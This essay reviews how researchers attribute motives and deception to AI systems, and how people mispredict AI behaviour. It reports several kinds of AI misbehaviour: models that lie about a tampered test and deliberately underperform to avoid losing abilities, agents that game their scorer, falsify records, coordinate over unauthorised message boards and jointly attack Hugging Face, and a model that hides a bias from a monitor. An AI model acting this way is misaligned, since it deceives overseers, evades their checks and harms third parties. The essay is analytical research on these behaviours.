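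In one situation, a model finds a note from an earlier instance of itself. The note says that the earlier instance made a test of AI abilities too easy because it had discovered that the test was connected with autonomous weapons. When someone later asked whether anything about the test had been suspicious, DeepSeek's R1 model lied in 46.9% of runs. When the note instead said that a human employee had tampered with the test for the same reason, R1 lied in only 7.4% of runs. We could have predicted the lies in the original situation by assuming that R1 wanted to hinder the weapons work, but that desire can't be the main explanation for them.

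Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour. They considered whether R1 trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). Changing the culprit also changes who would get the blame, so this comparison alone doesn't distinguish a wish to be consistent from a wish to avoid blame.

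In another situation, models took a maths test after reading that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove abilities from them instead of releasing them. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. The models were apparently trying to do what the user wanted and were mistaken about what that was, although their behaviour looked like self-preservation. R1's written reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. When Aditya and Gerson made it clearer that the user did not, while leaving the threat in place, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3.

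These tests work only if changing the prompt changes the belief. Aditya and Gerson first added a sentence saying that the test was meant to measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still did badly in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had read the sentence and found reasons to disregard it. A prompt change can also have side effects. When they presented another test as a casual guessing game, cheating by the model Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating, so the lower stakes probably reduced cheating by more than the measured drop. Aditya and Gerson therefore recommend changing the same belief in several unrelated ways and checking whether the results agree.

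An act can also have several reasons. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email seeking investment in a company, and discovered that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. It warned the recipients in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material reduced this to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, but the rate came close to zero only when Aditya and Gerson removed several possible motives at once. The rate also depended on who would receive the email. It was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. If Kimi had been acting only on an ethical objection to surveillance, these rates should have been much closer together. It seems to have cared partly about protecting people with money at stake.

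### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

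The agents' situation makes this motive plausible. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with instructions to break into a program through one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task, so an agent that wanted only the answer could have stopped there. But they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they found the answer and reject it if they had cheated. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents' belief that it did explains why they kept looking for ways to cheat when they could already produce the answers.

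The agents' written reasoning also supports this motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 in exploring whatever turned up. These categories overlap, so the counts of 97 and 89 are weak evidence of which motive mattered more. The model judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt to see how the scorer had treated it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published about a month before the investigators' report, described the agents as seeking information they needed to complete the evaluation, which fits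 both motives.

What the agents did before the attack is better evidence. They had found a way to exchange messages, and for more than a day they used it mostly to work on ways of fooling or tampering with the scorer. Their behaviour also varied with their beliefs. Agents that had already seen the answer to their task thought this would disqualify them, and some tried to erase the evidence or volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answer. One agent set up a device to send the others information about the scorer, then removed it after estimating that the device was more likely to ruin its own attempt than to help. Agents acting on beliefs about the scorer would behave this way, but this evidence is less convincing than an experiment because nobody controlled which agents had which beliefs.

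The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted an agent's perspective uncritically. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Among agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, so there are few non-participants whose beliefs could be compared with theirs.

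The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody could test what the agents would have done in other circumstances. About 95% of them ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. OpenAI deactivated the model after the attack, and the investigators couldn't question it.

### An explanation from training incentives

The way OpenAI trained the agents can also explain the attack. Reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI agents, strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward. If an automated scorer gives the reward, training can strengthen tricks that fool the scorer as well as honest solutions. A model that has learned to look for such tricks may then do so whenever it gets stuck, and it will stay stuck on an impossible task.

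Training may also explain why the agents worked together. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could have led them to treat requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a forum post, suggests that this created a feedback loop of misbehaviour. Both ideas are plausible but untested. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour, so there is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the agents' motive.

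The two explanations can both be true. A fox may raid a henhouse because it is hungry, and also because natural selection favoured foxes that get hungry. Similarly, training may have given the agents the goal of passing, and they may have attacked because of that goal and their belief about the scorer. But training could instead have given them a habit of joining whatever other agents are doing when a task is going badly. In that case, what they wrote about the scorer had little to do with why they joined.

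Researchers could separate the motive from the habit by changing what the agents believe:

| Change | If they wanted to understand the scorer | If they had a habit of joining in |
|---|---|---|
| Convince them that the scorer checks only the answer | They submit the answer they already have | They still join the attack |
| Give them the scorer's code | Most lose interest in Hugging Face | They still join the attack |
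| Show them other agents attacking a company that has no information about the scorer | Few join | Most join |

The agents would have to believe what the researchers told them, and R1's response to the added sentence shows that they might not. The result might also be mixed. Some agents ended their own attempts so that they could get information for others, so they weren't simply trying to pass their own tasks. They may have wanted to understand the scorer to help the group, which is still a reason. Another agent's stated reason, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," sounds more like the habit.

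To find out where a goal or habit came from, researchers would have to compare similar models trained with and without impossible tasks, or with and without a way to exchange messages, because changing prompts can't show this. OpenAI could do this, and it could also run the tests in the table on its restricted model. Outside researchers could try those tests on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though the results might not apply to the restricted model.

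### Whether an agent deceived anyone

Deception is harder to attribute than most motives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Showing that an agent did this requires establishing what it believed, what it wanted another person to believe, and what it hoped to gain.

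Suppose the coding agent tells the programmer that every test passes when one still fails. It may have misread the results. It may end all its reports this way because cheerful reports did well in training. Or it may know about the failure and want her to accept the work anyway. It is deceiving her only in the last case, but the false sentence is the same in all three.

Smith and colleagues use a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but probably by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has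 probably just learned a response. The programmer could try something similar by telling her agent that she will see the test results for herself. If it then stops making false reports, that is some evidence that it was trying to influence what she believed.

Even a system that learned to fool someone may not be trying to fool them. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this each time to hide its bias, or it could have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they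 say finding out would take further investigation.

A prompt also sometimes appears to change what a model believes, as Smith and colleagues show. A model that says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another may therefore be sincere in both, rather than lying in one. In experiments that ask a model to act as a dishonest character, it is also unclear whether anything beyond the character intends to deceive.

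In small experiments, at least 96 of the Hugging Face agents falsified the record of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

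This finding depends on who the agents thought would read the records. A false record misleads a human reader as much as a scorer, but if the agent had only the scorer in mind, misleading the human was a side effect. In one case, an agent planned to write code that would look "less suspicious". According to the AI model analysing the records, this meant less suspicious to an automated filter, but the phrase could equally mean less suspicious to a person.

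### Reading motives into anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly pursue goals their makers didn't intend). They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which they think relied too much on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to the animals, and lacked a clear theory. De Wynter (2026) also criticises researchers for reading motives into anecdotes.

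Ape language research shows how explaining behavior by reasons can go wrong. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or just pointed out some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought that Nim was making sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just signed. The teachers had interpreted Nim's signs as they would a person's, without checking what prompted them.

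Someone reading an AI agent's record can make the same mistake. Aditya and Gerson's results suggest that self-preservation, though a striking explanation, would have been the wrong one for a model that did badly on a test when doing so would let it keep its abilities. Their work supports Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, but it is also a reply, because it shows that researchers can test a motive with controls and sometimes rule it out. For instance, when they replaced the surveillance material in the email task with something mundane, Kimi's warnings fell from 65% to zero, so the material clearly prompted the warnings.

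Another reply is that an anecdote can show that something happens even when it can't show why. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a company has to respond to that before anyone has proved a motive. A critic who says the agents acted only out of habit is also making a claim about causes, and that claim needs evidence too.

The criticism applies only partly to Wijk and colleagues' finding, which rests on about 1,300 records rather than a few stories. The agents' behaviour before the attack also supports what the agents wrote. But the investigation had no control conditions, and an AI model chose many of the examples that the investigators read. The scorer is the best-supported motive, but the evidence doesn't establish that the agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had believed something else about the scorer.

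### Logging beliefs from the inside

Researchers might try to avoid these difficulties by looking inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that they explain AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record an AI's relevant beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as they change. A log for the coding agent might show that the agent believed at step 12 that the date code was faulty, gave up that belief at step 30, and wanted the tests to pass throughout.

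Such a log would be very useful for explaining what an agent did. The programmer could see whether her agent knew about the failing test when it reported success, and investigators could see whether the belief about the scorer was active when an agent joined the attack. Existing methods fall well short of producing such a log. They can often find activity that represents a topic, such as the date code, but logging a belief also requires knowing what the model represents about the date code, and whether it believes this, wants it or is only considering it.

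Friedman and Duede object that findings about a model's internals need behaviour to ground them. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity and label it "believes that the scorer checks how the answer was found". To justify the label, they would have to show that the pattern appears when the model has reason to believe this, and that strengthening or suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour as the belief should. Both tests involve the model's situation and behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem for deception detectors. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and they don't yet have them for strategic deception.

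A defender of thought logging can accept this. People first checked thermometers against other signs of heat, and now trust them where those signs are missing. In the same way, researchers could check a log in cases where behaviour makes a model's beliefs clear, then use it where behaviour is ambiguous. But a label that is right in simple cases may be wrong in harder ones. For example, a pattern that marks false statements in short quizzes might not appear when an agent is misleading someone over hundreds of steps.

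### Written reasoning as stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues relied on this text, which resembles the reasons people give for their actions. People's stated reasons are useful but can be wrong. A manager may sincerely say he hired someone for her experience, even though he would have hired her without it because they went to the same school.

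A model's written reasoning has one advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because the model wrote it before acting and could use it to decide what to do. Smolin and Wilder's finding that answers following the same passage of reasoning tend to agree suggests that the text, or something that goes with it, affects the answer. The Hugging Face agents also wrote openly about cheating and didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read it. Wijk and colleagues say this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the agents had little incentive to make their reasoning look better than it was.

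A model can be frank about its motives and still give an incomplete account of them. When Kimi warned people about the surveillance, it justified this by citing many motives at once. Removing the ethical material had the largest effect, but ethics wasn't the motive it cited most often. Aditya and Gerson therefore use a model's reasoning to find possible motives and to check whether a change in the prompt had the intended effect. They test the motives by looking at changes in behaviour.

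A model's written reasoning is especially weak evidence against the explanation that training caused its behavior. A model that cheats because training rewarded cheating may have no information about that cause, so its reasoning won't mention it. The reasoning will more likely contain whatever makes the next step seem sensible. Smith and colleagues think researchers can rely on written reasoning to label deception in current models, but warn that this may not remain a complete solution.

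It may be possible to test which parts of the reasoning matter. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep a model's response fixed, change the prompt, and measure how the change affects the probability of each next piece of text. They then train a small additional program to edit the model's internal activity so that the model responds to the original prompt as it would to the changed one. This helps them find where in the response the change matters. Training the program to reproduce the model's outputs worked better than training it to reproduce the internal activity, which fits Friedman and Duede's view that behaviour should come first.

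For an agent like those in the attack, researchers could change the prompt to say that the scorer checks only the answer. If this made the sentence "I need to find out how the scorer works" much less likely, that sentence depended on the agent's belief about the scorer. If the decision to join stayed just as likely, the belief probably wasn't why the agent joined. Im and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses, which they test by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

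## Where predictions modelled on people fail, and the stances proposed instead

Researchers can investigate why an AI system did something by running it hundreds of times with different prompts, but someone who asks a chatbot to plan her holiday can't do that and has to guess what it will get right. In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance*, Papagni and Koeszegi argue that treating such a system as if it had intentions is the only workable strategy for people like her. But researchers who have checked non-experts' guesses have found that people often expect an AI system to be more like a person than it is.

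### The argument that non-experts have no alternative

Papagni and Koeszegi start from the complexity of AI systems. If even the designers of early chess programs couldn't predict them from the program text, a layperson has little chance of predicting today's systems from their mathematics. But she has been explaining people by their intentions since early childhood. She can easily classify a chair as an object and a neighbour as a person, but an AI system is neither. Papagni and Koeszegi think people faced with something in between fall back on the framework they know best, so she is likely to explain the system by its intentions too.

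She can use this method without believing that the system has a mind. Papagni and Koeszegi reject Dennett's view that a system really has beliefs if the stance predicts it well, and they speak only of "seemingly intentional behaviour". They cite experiments by Pantelis and colleagues in which people watched simple shapes move around a simulated world and judged whether a shape was, for instance, attacking or fleeing. People judged more accurately when the shapes adapted sensibly to their surroundings.

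Their main example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move was so strange that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a winning move. Papagni and Koeszegi argue that laypeople could make sense of such moves only by supposing that AlphaGo intended to win. The example supports using this assumption to explain moves more than to predict them. The commentators presumably assumed all along that AlphaGo was trying to win, but they didn't expect the move because they expected it to play like a strong human.

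Papagni and Koeszegi attach several conditions to their claim. The strategy suits social interactions, but a mechanical view is better for a robotic lawnmower. Users should also be able to switch to a mechanical view when a system behaves irrationally, and designers can help by having the system point out that a fault is mechanical. Companies must also tell people that they are dealing with a machine before the interaction begins. For example, Google's Duplex system books appointments by telephone and says "hmm" and "uh" as people do. Papagni and Koeszegi do not object to the hesitations, as long as Duplex identifies itself at the start of the call.

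The condition about switching depends on users noticing when the human model has stopped working, and they may notice too late. Papagni and Koeszegi mention an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, after which some people were surprised that the car "didn't know pedestrians could jaywalk". They had apparently assumed that the car, like a human driver, would know that people cross roads in the wrong places.

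### Guessing one ability from another

Many human abilities are correlated. Someone who can answer questions about college physics can almost certainly do simple sums. In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected the abilities of AI agents to be highly correlated too, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences on a larger scale. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the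 researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce one.

Some of these revisions would have been badly wrong for Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about consumer spending became more confident that it could do a short sum. Llama-2 answered the spending question correctly but got the sum wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which act was clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school.

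To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, then checked these estimates against the models' answers. They scored each model from 0 to 1, and someone who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

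Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become too confident in them. Their results show the overconfidence more clearly than the ranking, since the models' scores differ very little. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best score at the 99% threshold, at 0.392. Because nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, both scores mean roughly that people would have put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60% on questions the model got wrong.

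Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on that ranking. Suppose two models can both do arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user tries both and rightly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic. She uses it only for that, and it always answers correctly. She concludes that the second can do all mathematics, so she gives it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds. It gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can.

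The models in this study are now several generations old, so their specific mistakes are out of date. The participants also saw only one answer from an unnamed model, whereas a regular user sees thousands. But people tend to infer one ability from another, and this will mislead them as long as a model's mix of strengths differs from a person's.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) credits Vafa and colleagues with showing that people make these inferences well about other people but poorly about language models. It also cites Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to language models, although those ideas don't fit them. Someone using the intentional stance has to decide where to relax the assumption of ideal rationality. If she relaxes it where a person would struggle, she may choose the wrong places for a language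 model.

### Expecting a machine to choose as people do

People also mispredict what an AI system will prefer. In January 2025, He and colleagues had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. Participants saw the exact instructions GPT-4o had received and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

One decision was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 80 tokens if both cooperate and 70 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator earns 60, so each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. The table gives the average results for this game and four other decisions.

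| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

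In eight of the nine decisions, people's average prediction was shifted from their own average choice toward what GPT-4o did, but by only 8% to 20% of the distance. In the ninth, the bet, people thought GPT-4o would take slightly more risk than they did, but it took much less.

Individual participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away 10 more of their 100 tokens than average expected GPT-4o to give away about 3.5 more than other participants expected. Generous people also predicted more generosity from GPT-4o in a decision they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

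In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would choose. They relied on their own preferences about as much as GPT-4o did, but their average predictions were much better. They expected 56% of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. Predicting other people's choices from one's own works reasonably well on average for people, because they belong to the group they are predicting, but it fails for GPT-4o because its choices are far from the human average.

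Dennett's procedure instead has the predictor work out the system's desires from its purpose and situation, but that also gives wrong answers here. If she supposes that GPT-4o wants to earn its user as many tokens as possible, she will correctly predict that it usually defects, but she will wrongly predict that it gives nothing away, when it gave away about half. If she supposes that it is generous, she will predict the gifts better but will probably expect it to cooperate. She needs either a more complicated set of desires or some experience of how GPT-4o behaves.

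Experience with AI doesn't seem to easily improve people's predictions of it. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who used AI more frequently were better at predicting GPT-4o. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that feedback can't fully stop people from overestimating or underestimating AI. It cites a 2015 experiment in which people became averse to an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they saw it beat a human.

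Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) showed 80 people passages of AI reasoning and asked them multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which. They were right only 29% of the time on average, and nobody did much better than the rest. Neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made a difference. A passage that reads like a person's train of thought can lead readers to connect the steps as a person would, but the model may have connected them differently.

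When people misjudge what a system will choose, improving the system can make them worse off. He and colleagues prove this for a simple mathematical model of someone deciding whether to let an AI system choose for her. In an example with invented numbers, her loss is the square of the error in the choice. If she makes a default choice, she loses 4 on average. Her AI system has an error of 5, so letting it choose would lose her 25. She thinks the error is only 2.5, so she expects to lose 2.5², or 6.25, and makes the default choice. The makers then reduce the error to 3. Still halving the error, she now expects to lose 1.5², or 2.25, so she lets the system choose and actually loses 9.

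GPT-4o had to answer these questions without reasoning first, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think self-projection is more likely to last. Two users with different tastes will expect different answers from the same model, so at least one of them will be wrong.

### When the circumstances are new

Even an observer who has learned how a particular system behaves can predict it wrongly when its situation changes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe usually claim that a system will do something drastic that it has never done before, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour reliably, all the evidence that it is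 an agent comes from situations in which nothing drastic happened. Shah asks why anyone should trust the stance in situations where it predicts human extinction. He thinks the argument needs further support, such as details of how the system works, trends in the behaviour of AI systems, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

Another commenter's example shows how the stance can fail without warning. Suppose a magnet hidden under a table pulls a metal ball back to the same spot whenever someone pushes it away. Without knowing about the magnet, we could predict the ball's movements accurately by supposing that it wants to be there. Those predictions will fail if someone removes the magnet, and we couldn't have foreseen this from the ball's past behaviour.

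The post's author replied to Shah that we can require an agent model to predict behaviour in new circumstances as well as familiar ones. As Shah says, building such a model takes further assumptions about how the system works and what its training favours. But these assumptions explain why the agent model will continue to hold and don't replace it, because people fear that AI systems will fail in ways that look like pursuing a goal. Shah agreed with this.

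Every stance arguably has this problem. Nobody can use the design stance to predict what a computer does in liquid helium, for example. But the agential stance can mislead people more easily, because a goal implies some action in every situation, while a manual covers only the situations its writers thought of. People can therefore draw definite predictions from the agential stance in situations where nobody has tested it. This is also why they want it, since predictions about new situations are more useful than predictions about familiar ones.

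For the programmer's coding agent, the extra evidence might be how it was trained. Suppose it has repaired two hundred faults, and she now gives it control of the server that runs the tests. Everything it has done so far fits both a desire for working software and a desire for passing tests, but only the second gives it a reason to tamper with the server. If she learns that its makers rewarded it for passing tests without checking how it passed them, she has reason to worry that it will tamper with the server.

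The programmer still can't tell from that information what the agent wants. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* draws on Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* to make this point. Training for reward explains how the system came about, but it doesn't directly follow that the system has reward, or anything else, as its goal. The programmer should first try the agent on a copy of the server, where tampering does no harm. Even then, she has to assume that the agent will treat the real server the same way.

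### A chatbot that apologises and repeats its mistake

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a summary of at most 100 words and gets one with 140. She complains, and it replies that it is very sorry and will keep to the limit from now on. Its next summary has 135 words.

If a person had made the apology, we would have had good reason to expect the next summary to be short enough. Someone who sincerely apologises has noticed his mistake and means to avoid repeating it, so if he repeats it straight away, we suspect that he didn't mean the apology or wasn't trying. Several researchers have proposed other ways to think about such a system, and the table applies their proposals to this case.

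| Approach | What it treats the chatbot as | What the apology means | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a person | Someone who regrets the mistake | It will try harder | A summary within the limit |
| Intentional stance | A rational agent, perhaps with false beliefs | It accepts that the last summary was too long | Another miscount, unless it gets a way to count |
| AI-stance | An expert in means with no ends of its own | It has made no resolution | A summary within the limit, if counting is part of its domain |
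| Depiction | A machine that depicts a character | The character is sorry | More apologies in character, while the length depends on the machine |
| Fictionalism | A character in its developers' story | It is sorry according to the story | Nothing definite about the length |
| Design stance | A product of training | It has learned to apologise when users complain | An apology after any complaint, fair or not |

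Dennett's version predicts the chatbot better than the model of a person does. If the chatbot is rational and wants to keep to the limit, the most likely explanation is that it falsely believes its summaries are short enough when it writes them. Without supposing that the chatbot regrets anything, the user can then predict that a word-counting program will help and that more apologies won't.

### The AI-stance

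Strasser and Wilby think that the intentional stance credits such systems with too much and the design stance with too little. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which is choosing suitable means to a fixed end, from reflective rationality, which is choosing and reconsidering the ends themselves. A person who takes the AI-stance they propose treats the system she is interacting with as having full instrumental rationality and no reflective rationality. She does this only within the domain the system was designed for.

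They defend this split by pointing out that an AI system's goals come from its designer or its user. Human experts usually know both what is worth doing and how to do it. A machine may be so good at working out how to do something that people can leave that entirely to it, yet have nothing to offer on what is worth doing.

This is useful advice about the chatbot's apology. A system that can't reconsider its ends hasn't resolved to do better, so the user shouldn't rely on its promise and should restate the word limit in each request. But under the AI-stance, she should also expect a fully competent attempt to meet the limit, and the chatbot has failed twice. Strasser and Wilby could reply that counting words is outside its domain. However, a chess program's domain is known in advance, whereas the user of a chatbot that will attempt anything may discover where its domain ends only when it makes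 a mistake.

There is also much evidence against treating language models as fully rational about means. Some keep answering when declining would earn them more, and many overestimate their chances of success. Strasser and Wilby's account of ends fits the evidence better, although an AI agent can acquire an end that neither its designer nor its user chose, as the coding agent did.

### Depictions and fictions

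The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer asked why people who know that a social robot is an artefact still talk to it as if it were a real agent. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. An audience member can answer the dummy's questions while knowing that it is made of wood.

In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) argue that Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance can help solve this puzzle and improve our understanding of robots as depictions. One way to combine these ideas is to take the intentional stance toward the character and the design stance toward the machine that presents it. The chatbot's user can then accept the character's apology, expect the character to stay polite, and count the words herself.

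Other researchers dispute this and think people treat social robots as real social agents. The comparison with a dummy is also weaker for chatbots. A ventriloquist decides what his dummy says, so an audience that knows him can guess what is coming, but nobody decides a chatbot's replies line by line. Users also can't always separate the character from the machine, because changing the persona can change what a system does as well as how it talks.

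Fisher's claim in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* is about what our statements mean, whereas Clark and Fischer's is about psychology. Some philosophers talk about possible worlds without believing that they exist, by putting "according to the fiction" in front of everything they say about them. Fisher proposes treating AI agents the same way. On this view, no AI agents really exist, but according to a fiction they do, and they have goals, intentions and responsibilities. Developers create the fiction by giving the agent its persona, goals and limits, whereas in Mallory's version the make-believe is part of the conversation.

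This is an unusual kind of fiction because an AI agent's developers want its statements to be true, whereas Dickens didn't expect his readers to believe that Scrooge or his business affairs were real. Fisher compares this kind of fiction to historical drama, which can convey facts about a period through its characters. The commands an agent carries out also have real effects.

In the story, then, the chatbot is sorry and will keep to the limit. A novelist can make a character reform just by writing it, but a chatbot whose instructions say it is careful with numbers may still miscount. The user therefore learns about the chatbot's manner from the story, but hardly anything about how long the next summary will be. This isn't a serious objection to Fisher, whose main purpose is to let people hold AI agents accountable within the fiction, but it means fictionalism can't replace the intentional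 stance as a way of predicting what those agents will do.

### Using the design stance instead

The design stance gives the most definite prediction about the apology. If training has taught the chatbot to apologise whenever a user complains, it should apologise even for mistakes it didn't make. The user can test this by telling it that a 95-word summary is over the limit. If it apologises again, its apologies are responses to complaints, and she can ignore them when she predicts what it will do next. If it points out that the summary has only 95 words, it can evidently count well enough when challenged, and she needs another explanation for its failures.

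Someone who knows how language models work could also have predicted the miscounting. The strings of characters that a model works with don't always match words, so it has no simple way to count the words it has written. Papagni and Koeszegi are right that most users don't know this. But a user can learn from a few failures that the chatbot is unreliable about length, without knowing why. This is a simple form of the design stance that requires no mathematics. Papagni and Koeszegi's claim that non-experts have only one workable strategy is therefore too strong, although it is more plausible for requests unlike any the user has tried before.

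The design stance can also lead people to overlook other useful ways of understanding a model. *Making the “stance” explicit* discusses the remark that GPT is "just a text predictor". This correctly describes what engineers first trained the model to do, but the word "just" adds the claim that no other way of understanding it is worth trying, and nothing about the training shows that. A user can't predict what a chatbot's next summary will contain from the rule that it apologises after complaints. She can make a much better prediction by supposing that it has understood the article and is trying to include the main points.

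She can take different stances toward different things the chatbot does. According to the forum post, attributing beliefs to models that have only been trained to predict text is very useful, but attributing goals to them adds little. A user could similarly rely on the chatbot's beliefs about the article, ignore its promises, and count the words with a program.

Researchers could test which of these approaches helps people most by teaching each one to a different group of users and asking them to predict a real chatbot's next replies. Thellman and Ziemke did something similar on a small scale by telling some participants what a robot could perceive. A larger experiment with chatbots should include both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, because a rule people learn from watching a chatbot summarise articles may not help them predict what it will do when asked to book a train.

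## From agency to experience, responsibility and moral status

Treating a system as an agent commits a user only to its having beliefs, goals and reasons. A user who counts her chatbot's words with a program can predict its next summary without deciding whether it feels sorry about the last one, whether it deserves blame, or whether insulting it would wrong it. But people who talk about a system as an agent often also claim that it has feelings, that it is responsible for what it does, and that someone could wrong it.

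One of these claims can be true of something when another is false. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear can feel pain, and anyone who tortured it for fun would wrong it, but nobody blames it for theft. Conversely, people hold a company answerable for breaking a contract, although few of them think it feels anything.

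Philosophers use "moral agent" for something that is answerable for its conduct, and "moral patient" for something that matters for its own sake and that people can wrong. Someone who scratches a neighbour's self-driving car wrongs the neighbour, but he also wrongs the car only if the car is a moral patient.

### Agency and experience

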